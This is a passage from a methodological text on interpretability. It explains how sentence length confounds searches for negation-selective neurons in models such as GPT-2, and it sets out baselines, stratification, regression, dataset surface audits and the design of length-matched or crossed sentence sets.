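The length baseline has to use the same test as the neurons. Over all 80 sentences of the example, token count has an AUC of 0.62, which suggests only a mild length effect. The invented neuron has an AUC of 0.61, slightly lower because it tracks length with added noise. But if the neurons were ranked with a paired test, the matching baseline is to guess that the longer sentence of each pair is the negated one, and that guess is right for every pair. Reporting the pooled 0.62 next to a paired t of 8.9 would therefore badly understate the length effect.

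If the baseline involves fitting a classifier, both sentences of a pair should go into the same part of the data, either training or test. The baseline should also allow for nonlinear relationships. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe on a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a programming task. The probe had an AUC of 0.881. Logistic regression on prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.657, and a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network did no better. Length is therefore unlikely to account for most of the probe's performance, even through a nonlinear relationship.

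A strong length baseline undermines a probe's result. *REACT* (2026) tried to detect unsafe reasoning early, using pairs of safe and unsafe continuations of the same prompt. Its hidden-state probe scored 0.698, while length alone scored 0.826. The probe may still have picked up something about safety, but its score is not evidence of that.

Pooled baselines can also mislead when a dataset mixes templates. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models judge sources, length alone had an AUC of 0.81 across three subject areas combined, but 0.49 in one of them and 0.94 in another, because the templates differed in length. A set of negated sentences needs a separate length baseline for each cue and template, since "cannot" may add no tokens while "by no means" adds three.

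Many probing studies use a stronger baseline, a classifier trained on the words of the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) states that a probe counts as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a word-based classifier and always guessing the most common label. This standard can be hard to meet. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe for one model, Gemma.

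The rule doesn't apply to negation. A word-based classifier can score perfectly by detecting the negation cue, so even a genuine negation neuron couldn't beat it. The length-only baseline is more useful here because it leaves out the cue.

### The slope on length among affirmative sentences

The baseline describes the sentences. To find out whether a particular neuron is affected, the researcher fits a line to its values on the affirmative sentences alone, with token count as the predictor. These sentences contain no negation cue, so a response to negation can't contribute to the slope. If $\hat b_A$ is the slope and $\overline{\Delta L}$ the mean number of tokens that negation adds, the part of the difference that length does not explain is

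$$\hat\beta_P = \bar D - \hat b_A\,\overline{\Delta L} .$$

For the invented neuron, the slope is 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.007. The predicted and observed differences are both 0.2, leaving a remainder of zero. The remainder has a standard error of about 0.023, so 40 pairs would be enough to detect a real response to negation of 0.1 on top of the length effect.

The precision of the fitted slope depends on how much the affirmative sentences vary in length. If they all have five tokens, no slope can be fitted, and the effects of length and negation can't be separated using this set.

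A straight line also poorly describes position neurons that switch on and off. For example, a neuron might have the value 1 at positions up to 5 and 0 after that. In the 40-pair set, its value drops from 1 to 0 in the five shortest pairs and doesn't change in the others, so its mean difference is −0.125. The fitted slope is −0.083, so the formula would attribute a third of the difference to negation, although the neuron responds only to position. Plotting the average activation at each length would reveal the problem.

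### Comparing sentences of equal length

Stratification requires no assumption about the shape of the length effect. The researcher sorts all sentences by token count, compares negated with affirmative ones within each count and averages the results. In the example, this compares the six-token negated sentences, whose affirmative partners have five tokens, with the six-token affirmative ones. Seven lengths, from 6 to 12 tokens, contain both kinds. The researcher excludes the five-token affirmative sentences and the 13-token negated ones because they have no counterpart of the same length.

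Within these strata, the invented length neuron has an AUC of 0.50. The on-off neuron, which is inactive at every position from 6 onward, also shows no difference. The table compares the invented length neuron with a second one that has the same noise, but whose activation doesn't depend on position and is 0.2 higher in negated sentences.

| Measure on the 40 pairs | Length neuron | Negation neuron |
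|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paired t | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| AUC over all sentences | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Slope on length, affirmative sentences | 0.20 | 0 |
| Difference not explained by the slope | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUC among sentences of equal length | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Mean difference and paired t don't distinguish the two neurons. The gap in the third row is a useful hint but not proof, since a real negation neuron that also varied with topic would have a low AUC over all sentences too.

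*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) shows how much comparing sentences of equal length can change a result. The paper tests ways to predict how many separate statements human annotators would find in a sentence. Token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' counts, higher than two of the three embedding probes. An established tool that counts ideas from parts of speech had a correlation of 0.66, but this fell to −0.18 after controlling for token count. On 2,341 pairs of sentences with identical token counts, the tool picked the sentence with more statements only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The probes kept partial correlations of 0.40 to 0.49 and were right on 67 to 71% of the pairs.

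Exact matching can leave too few examples. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared mathematics problems with factual questions, which length alone separated with an AUC of 0.994, and strict matching left only 20 examples. Nabi then drew on more datasets and matched lengths in bins ten tokens wide, which gave 400 examples but left length with an AUC of 0.66. (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) similarly matched histograms of prompt length in characters.) Ten-token bins are useless for minimal pairs because sentences of five and six tokens would usually fall in the same bin, so each stratum has to be a single token count.

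Matching sentences for length also makes their content differ. "The old door is open." and "The door is not open." both have six tokens in GPT-2, but the first has an extra adjective. Suppose a neuron's activation doesn't depend on position but falls by 0.1 for each adjective, and the longer affirmative sentences are longer only because they have more adjectives. At equal length, the negated sentence always has one adjective fewer, so its activation is 0.1 higher and the neuron appears to respond to negation. The slope method leads to the same mistake. The affirmative sentences have a slope of −0.1, which predicts lower activations for the negated ones, so the absence of any drop looks like a response to negation. The original minimal pairs, despite their faults, would have correctly shown that this neuron doesn't change.

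### When regression on length can help

It is tempting to replace these checks with one regression that includes both polarity and length:

$$y = \alpha + \beta_P \cdot \text{negated} + \beta_L \cdot L + \text{noise}.$$

Whether a regression can separate the effect of negation from that of length depends on where the variation in length comes from. A regression that gives each pair its own intercept uses only differences within pairs. If negation always adds exactly one token, negation and length are perfectly collinear within pairs, and the regression, like the paired contrast, can estimate only the sum of the negation coefficient $\beta_P$ and the length coefficient $\beta_L$.

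Without the pair intercepts, the software returns a unique estimate without a warning. In the 40-pair set, the variance inflation factor, a standard check for collinearity, is 1.05, where 1 means no collinearity. The estimate of $\beta_L$ comes from comparing long sentences with short ones in other pairs. It is correct for the invented neuron, whose response is linear in length and whose sentences differ in nothing else that matters. For the on-off neuron and the adjective neuron, it is wrong for the same reasons as the slope among affirmative sentences.

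The assumed shape of the length effect can matter. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) studied the path of a model's hidden states as it generates an answer, and corrected its measurements for answer length in four ways: using a logarithm, a power of the length, logarithms on both sides, and matching in bins. The difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones on programming problems remained after correction, but for one of the two main measures its estimated size depended on the correction. One other statistic was still moderately correlated with length after the main correction. It is therefore worth plotting the corrected values against length, which takes a few minutes.

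Another common method is to regress length out of every activation and repeat the analysis on the residuals. Di Cicco did this for each of the 2,560 coordinates of the hidden state, fitting the regression on training data only, and the probe's AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. This was reasonable because prompt length and success were only loosely related. In a contrast set where all affirmative sentences have five tokens and all negated ones have six, the same procedure would remove the entire difference between the two groups from every neuron, including a true negation neuron, so a candidate's disappearance after the correction would not show that it tracks length.

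Dividing by length is a weaker adjustment than regressing it out. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used the number of hedging words such as "maybe" in a model's answers to predict whether the answers were correct, with an AUC of 0.807. Regressing out answer length reduced the AUC to 0.474, while dividing the count by length reduced it only to 0.611. The mean readout also divides by the number of tokens, so it doesn't count as a control for length either.

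Regression is more reliable when negation adds different numbers of tokens in different pairs. The researcher can then regress the paired differences $D_i$ on $\Delta L_i$, and the intercept estimates the response to negation when no token is added. With ten pairs each for "cannot", "not", "does not" and "by no means", which add 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens in the earlier examples, the intercept for the invented neuron would be 0 with a standard error of about 0.04. But each amount of added length comes from a particular cue. If a neuron responds more to "by no means" because the phrase is emphatic, the extra response will appear in the regression as a length effect. Crossed designs avoid this problem by varying length and negation independently.

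A length covariate can be non-significant even when length has an effect. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) measured how much a word's usual meaning interferes when a prompt redefines it, and included a difference in token count in a regression over 7,744 observations. The coefficient for that difference was −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.31. Average interference in the 11 models ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 on the same scale, so the data are compatible with either no effect of token count or a noticeable one.

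### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing each of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons at the 5% level would produce about 1,800 false positives even if none differed between conditions. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/36{,}864$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$. With 40 pairs, the threshold for a neuron to pass is a paired t of about 5.7.

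The invented neuron has a test statistic of 8.9, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly $5 \times 10^{-11}$. If 1% of the model's neurons, or about 369, behaved like it, nearly all of them would pass the corrected threshold, compared with an expected 0.05 chance findings among the rest. The correction would limit chance findings as intended, but the list would still consist almost entirely of neurons that respond to sentence length.

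More data makes this problem worse. With 40 pairs, a neuron has to change by about 0.13 per position to reach the threshold, but with 400 pairs and the same noise, 0.035 is enough, so neurons with weaker length effects also pass the threshold. Repeating the experiment on fresh pairs doesn't help if the new negated sentences are also longer. A permutation test that randomly swaps the labels within pairs doesn't help either, because it tests only whether the two conditions differ, and they do differ for a length neuron.

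### Surface audits of current datasets

Length is one of many surface features that can reveal a label, and recent audits of published datasets test several at once. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used the version that pairs each of 790 questions with a true and a false answer. They trained a logistic regression on six features of the answer text: whether it opens with a negation, the number of negation words, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. The classifier had no access to the question. They kept both answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold and compared the result with a null distribution obtained by swapping labels within pairs.

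The six features identified the true answer with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Negation accounted for most of this performance, since removing the two negation features lowered the AUC to 0.592, while removing word count alone lowered it by only 0.005. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Negation is the confound in this dataset, so a search for neurons that respond to truth could easily find negation neurons instead.

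Namjoo and colleagues ran the same audit on 13 other datasets, with very uneven results.

| Dataset | AUC from six surface features | Role of length |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 | 0.544 without the length and regularity features |
| MedHallu | 0.821 | Word count alone gives 0.710 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 | Small; negation dominates |
| VitaminC | 0.550 | 0.503 without the length and regularity features |
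| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.500 without the length and regularity features |

In HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with invented ones, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, reuses more than 10,000 of these examples with their labels, so it has the same length difference in that portion of its data.

Surface features other than length can also distinguish two sets of text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) used 27 features that ignore word identity, such as sentence length and punctuation rates, to separate human from machine text. The F1 scores ranged from 0.833 to 0.997, but document length revealed the label in only two of the collections. In two others, much of the difference was in average word length. Checking only token counts would have missed the problem in most of these datasets, so punctuation,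 word length and character count are also worth checking in a negation set.

Filtering a dataset can bring a length effect back. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a test of whether one statement follows from another, and reports how well a rule can guess the label from the relative length of the statement. Filtering reduced the rule's F1 score from 51% to 39% on the normal set, but the score was 54% on the hard set. The paper attributes the rise to an imbalance of labels in that set. A researcher who drops sentences after the audit, for instance because the model misreads them, should repeat the audit.

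Namjoo and colleagues also developed a program to repair a set of pairs. It repeatedly removes the pair that contributes most to the surface difference, then puts back any pair that does no harm. For TruthfulQA, it kept 476 of the 790 pairs and reduced the AUC to 0.528. This approach needs some pairs in which the difference runs in the opposite direction. A contrast set where "not" adds one token to every affirmative sentence has no such pairs. Pruning might lower the pooled AUC by favouring sentences of widely different lengths, but the difference within each remaining pair would still be one token.

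### Which of two correlated features a probe learns

Many studies train a probe on all the neurons of a layer instead of ranking them one by one. If length and negation always vary together in the training sentences, the labels can't determine which of the two the probe should learn. For a simple probe that uses the difference between the two class means, algebra shows what determines which one it learns.

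Let $u$ be the average change in the layer's activations caused by negation, and $v$ the change caused by the extra length. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, a long negated sentence lies at $(u+v)/2$ and a short affirmative one at $-(u+v)/2$. The probe's direction is therefore $u+v$. Now give it a short negated sentence, which lies at $(u-v)/2$. Its score is

$$\frac{(u-v)\cdot(u+v)}{2} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2}{2} .$$

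This kind of probe classifies a sentence as "negated" (a positive score) if negation changes the activations more than length does, and as "affirmative" if length changes them more, where each change is measured by its squared size. This result assumes that the two changes add up, and other classifiers can weigh features differently. It also suggests that the risk of a length confound is greatest in layers with many position neurons, which in GPT-2 are the first few.

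Both features give the right answer on the training data, so that data can't show which one the classifier learned. To separate truth from surface style, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the representations of nine models using TruthfulQA, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer was long, hedged and opened with a negation, and the true answer was a short, plain statement. Five of the nine scored below 50%, so they mostly followed the style. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right 26.7% of the time. Training on the pruned dataset raised its accuracy to 45.0%, and raised that of the SmolLM2-1.7B classifier from 42.7% to 63.4%. Some classifiers, such as the one based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly changed.

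On another 131 pairs, written without instructions to alter the style, the choice of training set made no significant difference for any of the nine classifiers. The Llama classifier scored 63.4% after training on the full dataset and 61.1% after training on the pruned one. An ordinary test set would not have shown that the Llama classifier trained on the full dataset had learned mostly style.

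## Writing affirmative and negated sentences of equal length

A researcher who writes new sentences can avoid most of these problems by giving the affirmative and negated versions the same number of tokens. The simplest way is to put another word where "not" would go. "The door is now open." and "The door is not open." both have six tokens in GPT-2, and their shared words are in the same positions. The last-token rule then compares two full stops at position 6, and the mean and maximum are each taken over six tokens in both sentences.

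Every method of matching length makes the sentences differ in some other way. The table gives an example of each method, with GPT-2 token counts that include the full stop.

| Method | Affirmative sentence | Negated sentence | Tokens in each | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral word | The door is now open. | The door is not open. | 6 | "Now" implies a change |
| Affirmative particle | The door is indeed open. | The door is not open. | 6 | "Indeed" adds emphasis |
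| Affix | The task is possible. | The task is impossible. | 5 | The content word changes |
| Antonym | The door is open. | The door is closed. | 5 | No negation cue |
| Filler | The door is ### open. | The door is not open. | 6 | Unnatural text |
| Selection | The train left at noon. | The door is not open. | 6 | Unrelated content |

In the simple model of a neuron used earlier, matching makes $\Delta L$ zero, so the length effect drops out. But the neuron may also respond to the control word. If control word $c$ changes its value by $\gamma_c$, the expected difference is

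$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] = \beta_P - \gamma_c .$$

The contrast therefore measures the response to negation minus the response to the control word. A neuron whose activation falls by 0.1 on "now" and does not respond to negation gives the same result as one whose activation rises by 0.1 on "not".

### Replacing "not" with a neutral word

Psychologists who study how people understand negation had to solve the same problem, since longer phrases take longer to read. In *Can We Prepare to Negate?* (2020), Dudschig and Kaup reused a task from their 2018 study, *How Does "Not Left" Become "Right"?*, in which people press a left or right key according to phrases such as "now left" and "not left". The 20 participants read the phrases in German, where "jetzt" (now) and "nicht" (not) have five letters each. One of these words appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a pause of 100 to 1,500 milliseconds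 and then the word for "left" or "right".

People took 645 milliseconds on average to respond after "nicht" and 525 after "jetzt", and made about twice as many errors after "nicht" (6.2% against 3.2%). A longer pause did not reduce the difference. Length can't explain the difference, because the two phrases have the same number of words and letters and end in the same word. The control word could in principle have contributed, since a difference would also appear if "jetzt" were especially easy to respond to. Dudschig and Kaup replicated the experiment with tick marks, crosses and arrows in place of words, which makes that explanation less likely.

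English "now" is an even closer match for "not". The words differ only in their last letter, so they also match in a model that keeps a running count of characters. "Now" adds little meaning to a two-word instruction, but "The door is now open" implies that the door was closed until recently. A neuron that responds to changes over time would have a higher value in this sentence than in "The door is not open", so negation would appear to suppress it. The negated sentence also describes a closed door, so a neuron that responds to closed doors might have similar values in both sentences, and the researcher would miss it.

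No word that fits in this slot is free of meaning. The following are all single tokens in GPT-2.

| Control word | What it adds to "The door is … open." |
|---|---|
| now | The door was closed before |
| still | The door was open before and might have closed |
| already | The door opened earlier than expected |
| also | Something else is open too |
| always | The door is open at all times |
| indeed | Someone has said or suggested that it is open |

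Other negation cues need other controls. The next table suggests some, again with GPT-2 token counts.

| Cue | Negated sentence | Control sentence | Tokens in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| isn't | The door isn't open. | The door is now open. | 6 |
| never | The door is never open. | The door is always open. | 6 |
| by no means | The door is by no means open. | The door is at this moment open. | 8 |
| does not | The door does not open. | The door does indeed open. | 6 |
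| no | No door is open. | Each door is open. | 5 |

"Always" suits "never" better than "now" does, because "never" makes a claim about all times as well as negating the sentence. Yoon and colleagues had a language model check whether each of their negated questions negated the whole original question, and 16.9% failed. Of those failures, 84% used "never", and the model failed most of these because it judged that the word had added a meaning about time. Three of the researchers also rated a sample of 240 questions, and they disagreed most often about "never".

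Verbs without an auxiliary are awkward because negating them adds "does" or "did" as well as "not". Yoon and colleagues partly solved this by changing the affirmative "Who influenced" to "Who did influence", which reduced the difference from "Who did not influence" from two words to one. Adding "indeed" makes the lengths equal but makes the sentence doubly emphatic. It is easier to choose sentences that already contain "is", "will" or "can".

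### Affirmative particles

Some languages, such as Spanish, have an affirmative word that can go where the negation goes: "sí" (yes) can come before the verb, just as "no" can. Beltrán, Morera and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation*, used this to write affirmative and negated versions of 532 five-word sentences, always with the verb third. One pair is "Ahora sí cortarás el pan" (now you will cut the bread) and "Ahora no cortarás el pan" (now you will not cut the bread).

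The 27 participants read the sentences one word at a time. Shortly after the verb appeared, a colored circle signaled whether to press a key or hold back. Beltrán and colleagues recorded brain activity in the theta band (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), which rises when people hold back a response. When participants had to hold back, theta activity rose less in negated sentences (0.58) than in affirmative ones (0.70). When they had to press the key, polarity made no significant difference. This pattern also helps to rule out the control word as the cause, because a general difference in the response to "sí" and "no" should have appeared in both kinds of trial.

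Beltrán and colleagues also counterbalanced polarity across participants. Half read a given sentence with "sí" and the other half read it with "no", so both conditions had the same content overall and nobody saw both versions. Nothing carries over from one run of a language model to the next, so a researcher can run both versions of every sentence through it. Counterbalancing is still useful if several test sentences share one input, because the first version could affect how the model processes the second.

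The verbs for physical actions matched those for mental events in frequency and length, and the verbs on trials with a key press matched those on trials without one. On the physical-action trials, the verbs averaged 6.28 letters whether or not the trial included a key press. A paper on negation neurons could usefully report the same figures for its own conditions, giving length in tokens as well as letters.

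The particle "sí" has the advantage over "now" of marking polarity explicitly, as "no" does. A neuron that responds to any explicit polarity marking will therefore have similar values in the two sentences and will not look selective for negation. With "now" as the control, that neuron could be mistaken for a negation neuron. The disadvantage of "sí" is that it adds emphasis. Spanish sentences don't normally need it, and "Ahora sí" suggests that something will happen this time although it didn't before.

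Translation can also easily break the match in length. Beltrán and colleagues' English versions, "Now you will cut the bread" and "Now you will not cut the bread", have six and seven words. Even in Spanish, a tokenizer trained mainly on English may split "sí" because of its accent but keep "no" whole.

The nearest English affirmative counterpart to "not" is probably "indeed". Zhou and colleagues describe their pairs as differing only by an inserted negation, but their printed example compares "An animal that is indeed an amphibian" with "An animal that is not an amphibian". If the other pairs follow this example, the affirmative and negated prompts are much better matched than the description suggests. However, "indeed" usually confirms something already said or suspected, and it is much rarer than "not".

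### Affixes and antonyms

"The task is possible." and "The task is impossible." have five tokens each and need no control word. But the negation is inside the content word, so the sentences have different words at position 4. A neuron whose activation differs between these words may respond to negation, to the word "impossible" or to something associated with it, such as failure. One pair can't distinguish these explanations, so a researcher needs many pairs with different prefixes and unrelated meanings, such as "legal" and "illegal" or "happy" and "unhappy".

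Searching for prefixes is not enough to find these pairs. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* points out that "atypical" contains a negative prefix while "attention" only begins with the same letter, so the paper relies on existing lists of negative words. The words also vary widely in frequency. Among the paper's training examples with affixal cues, "unable" accounts for 10.3% and "uncarved" for 0.004%. A researcher who keeps only pairs in which both words are single tokens loses most of the rare words, so the result applies mainly to common ones.

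It is also uncertain whether "impossible" and "not possible" are processed the same way. People seem to process them differently. In *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, the overall results indicated that spoken affirmative sentences were the easiest to process, followed by those with a separate negation word and then those with a negative prefix.

There is some indirect evidence of overlap in language models. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) calculated the average difference between a model's activations on negated and affirmative sentences, then subtracted it while the model was translating. The subtraction reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 cases where the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling". However, the Chinese sentences contained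 an ordinary negation word, so the result concerns how models produce affixal negation. Neurons may still respond differently when a model reads it.

Antonyms such as "open" and "closed" also match in length but contain no negation cue. An antonym can also differ in meaning from the negated word. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), people rated phrases such as "not good" on a scale from bad to good. Ratings for negated adjectives moved towards the opposite end but stayed closer to the middle than ratings for the antonyms. "Not open" and "closed" are closer in meaning because a door has to be one or the other. Even so, a neuron that responds to "closed" may be responding to doors, shops or endings rather than to negation.

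Antonyms are more useful as a separate condition. *Negation interacts with motivational direction in understanding action sentences* used Spanish opposites of equal length, such as "Incluyó el pan" (he or she included bread) and "Excluyó el pan" (excluded bread), in both affirmative and negative versions. In such a set, a neuron that responds to exclusion will respond to the verb whether or not the sentence is negated.

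### Filler tokens

Zuanazzi and colleagues used filler to keep the adjective in third position whether it had no modifiers, one or two. Each of the two slots before the adjective held "not", "really" or the placeholder "###". This gives nine combinations, including "### ### good", "### not good", "really not good" and "not not good". The rating experiment used 12 adjectives, making 108 phrases, and a second experiment, which recorded brain activity, used 8 adjectives, making 72 phrases.

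People responded more slowly to phrases with one modifier and the placeholder "###" than to phrases with two real modifiers, even though those contain more to interpret. The result held in a replication with 55 new participants. Zuanazzi and colleagues suggest that the placeholder may slow processing and that its effect needs separate study.

They also left "### ### good" out of most of the brain analyses because it has no words to combine, and used it only as a baseline in one. The affirmative phrases in the other analyses therefore all contained "really". Opposite adjectives were harder to distinguish from the brain recordings after "not" than in these phrases. Negation may weaken the adjective's representation, as the paper concludes, but "really" could also have strengthened it in the affirmative phrases.

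A language model is unlikely to ignore a placeholder either. In the Markdown format, "###" introduces a heading, so models will have seen it mostly at the start of a line and hardly ever in the middle of a sentence. A neuron that responds to formatting or odd text could have a higher value on "The door is ### open." than on the negated sentence and seem to be suppressed by negation. Unlike masked padding, this filler is part of the text the model reads. (A deception study discussed later also padded its prompts with filler.)

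Ordinary words make more natural filler, but where they go matters. All the sentences below have six tokens in GPT-2.

| Sentence | Position of "door" | Position of "open" | Position of the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is not open. | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| The door is now open. | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| The old door is open. | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Today the door is open. | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| The door is open today. | 2 | 4 | 6 |

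The last three sentences match the negated one in length, but each has a content word in a different place. This is a small problem for a last-token readout, since the full stops line up. For a readout at "open", the last sentence brings back the original confound. With "The old door" or "Today the door", the activations on "door" can differ from those in the negated sentence even before "not" appears, so the researcher can't use the words before the cue to check for padding errors.

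### Selecting sentences of equal length

A researcher can also select unedited sentences so that the two groups have the same distribution of lengths. For each negated sentence of 14 tokens, for example, the researcher draws an affirmative one of 14 tokens from the same source. This keeps the text natural, requires no control word, and allows forms of negation that are hard to replace word for word.

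Natural sentences with different negation cues can be close in length. The Wikipedia sentences in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* average 22.3 words for affixal cues, 22.2 for single words and 22.9 for longer expressions. But these figures are averages, and they count words rather than tokens, so it is safer to match sentences individually by exact token count.

The cost is statistical noise. Take the negation neuron from the 40-pair example, with a response of 0.2 and noise of 0.1, and suppose that its value also varies between sentences because of their subject, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Minimal pairs cancel this variation and give a paired t of 8.9. With 40 unrelated sentences in each group, the standard error is

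$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(0.1^2+0.3^2)}{40}} \approx 0.071 ,$$

so t falls to about 2.8. Getting back to 8.9 would take ten times as many sentences.

Adding more sentences won't remove systematic differences in content. People don't negate statements at random, and negated sentences in an encyclopedia may more often concern failures, exceptions or corrected mistakes. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* took affirmative examples from the same article where possible, which keeps the general topic similar but not the statement. Affirmative sentences also have no negation cue whose position could be matched, but the position of the main verb is a reasonable replacement.

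It may be better to start with natural sentences and edit them. Nguyen and colleagues did this with sentences from FLORES-200, a collection used to test translation. One language model selected sentences whose main clause could sensibly be negated and wrote the opposite version. Another checked that the result was grammatical and that the rest of the meaning was unchanged. They kept the 216 sentences that passed in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Their edits did not match length, but a researcher could add a control word to the affirmative version during editing. The pairs would then have natural content and equal length, and most of the variation between sentences would still cancel.

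### Using several control words

Substitution usually gives the best match, and its main weakness is that the result depends on the control word. Using several words makes this dependence visible. Each base sentence then has one negated version and, say, four controls:

- The door is now open.
- The door is still open.
- The door is also open.
- The door is indeed open.

Consider a neuron that ignores negation but falls by 0.2 on "now", with the same noise of 0.1. In 40 pairs with "now" as the only control, the mean difference is 0.2 and the paired t is 8.9, exactly as for a real negation neuron. If the researcher runs all four controls and averages them for each base sentence, the mean difference drops to 0.05. The standard deviation of the differences is

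$$\sqrt{0.1^2+\frac{0.1^2}{4}} \approx 0.112 ,$$

and t is about 2.8. A neuron that really rises by 0.2 on negated sentences would have a t of 11.3.

Averaging dilutes the effect of one unusual control word but doesn't remove it. With 400 base sentences, t for the "now" neuron is back at 8.9. The researcher should also report the difference for each control word separately. For the "now" neuron, the four differences are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, while for the negation neuron they are all about 0.2. Ranking neurons by the smallest of the four, after checking that all have the same sign, would put the negation neuron well above the "now" neuron.

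The unit of analysis is the base sentence. The four comparisons for each base sentence use the same negated sentence, so treating all 160 pairs as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

The control words should add different kinds of meaning. "Now", "still" and "already" all concern time, and a neuron that responds to time could affect all three contrasts in the same way, so "also" and "indeed" are better additions to "now". Each control sentence should also make sense. "The capital of Spain is already Madrid", for example, is grammatical but strange. Yoon and colleagues checked their negated questions for grammar, ambiguity and unintended changes in meaning, and the same checks would work for control sentences.

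### A checklist for matched sentences

Before running the experiment, the researcher can check each pair on five points.

1. Both sentences have the same number of tokens in the tokenizer of the model under study. Equal word counts are not enough. Nguyen and colleagues found that the Chinese negation word can merge with the word after it into a single token, as in 不高 ("not tall"), so a visible extra character may add no token at all.
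2. The cue and its substitute stand at the same position. "The door now is open." has six tokens, but "now" is third and "not" is fourth in the negated sentence.
3. The word used for the readout stands at the same position. This needs special attention in French, where negation usually surrounds the verb. In "ne taille pas" (does not prune), the verb moves one word later and everything after it moves two.
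4. The final token is the same. If the researcher leaves out the full stop, "The task is possible" and "The task is impossible" end in different words, and a last-token readout compares those words directly.
5. The cue and its substitute, or the two content words in an affixal pair, are similarly frequent. GPT-2's list of merges gives a rough indication because common combinations come first. "Not", "also" and "now" all come early in the list, and "indeed" comes much later.

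## Varying length and negation independently

A matched pair that passes all five checks controls for length but doesn't measure its effect. Comparing "The door is now open." with "The door is not open." shows how a neuron responds to "not" in a six-token sentence. It doesn't show how the neuron responds to an extra token, so the researcher can't tell how much of an earlier, unmatched result came from length. It also doesn't show whether the neuron responds to "not" in shorter or longer sentences. Crossing length and negation, so that one set of sentences includes both polarities at every length, answers both questions.

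### Four sentences instead of two

Suppose a neuron's last-token value is 0.2 times the number of tokens, plus 0.1 if the sentence is negated. The smallest crossed set gives these averages:

| | Affirmative | Negated | Effect of negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | It is now open. (1.0) | It is not open. (1.1) | 0.1 |
| 6 tokens | The door is now open. (1.2) | The door is not open. (1.3) | 0.1 |
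| Effect of one more token | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

A study that ignored length would in effect compare the short affirmative sentence with the long negated one and find a difference of 0.3. Negation accounts for only 0.1 of this, and length accounts for the other 0.2, or two thirds of the apparent selectivity. Comparing only six-token sentences would also have given the correct 0.1 for negation, but it would not have explained the other 0.2.

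Crossing length with negation doesn't reduce precision. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the researcher uses 160 sentences. If the sentences form 80 pairs of a single length, the standard error of the negation effect is $0.1\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.016. If they form 40 sets of four, the standard error is the same, because every sentence still contributes to the comparison. The sets of four also measure the effect of length with the same precision.

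The length effect is harder to interpret than the polarity effect. The longer sentences in the table have a noun where the shorter ones have a pronoun, so a neuron that responds to "door" would appear to respond to length. Its polarity effect would still be correct, since both sentences in a row have the same subject. To study length itself, a researcher should lengthen the sentences in several ways, for example with "The old door" or "Today it". Three or more lengths are better than two, because two can't distinguish a neuron whose activation rises steadily from one that switches on at position 6.

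### When the effect of negation depends on length

The two properties interact if negation has a different effect at different lengths. With $A$ and $N$ for the affirmative and negated averages, the interaction is

$$I = (N_{\text{long}} - A_{\text{long}}) - (N_{\text{short}} - A_{\text{short}}) .$$

The interaction between length and negation is zero for the neuron above. Many real neurons probably have a nonzero interaction, because a feed-forward neuron passes its input through a nonlinear function. In OPT this function is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For example, a neuron's input might be −0.3 for the short affirmative sentence, with an extra token adding 0.2 and negation adding 0.3.

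| | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| It is now open. | −0.3 | 0 |
| It is not open. | 0.0 | 0 |
| The door is now open. | −0.1 | 0 |
| The door is not open. | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The effects of length and negation add up in the neuron's input, but only the long negated sentence activates it. Its slope on length is zero among affirmative sentences, so using the slope check for existing sets, we would attribute the whole 0.2 to negation. Only the short negated sentence shows that negation alone isn't enough to activate the neuron.

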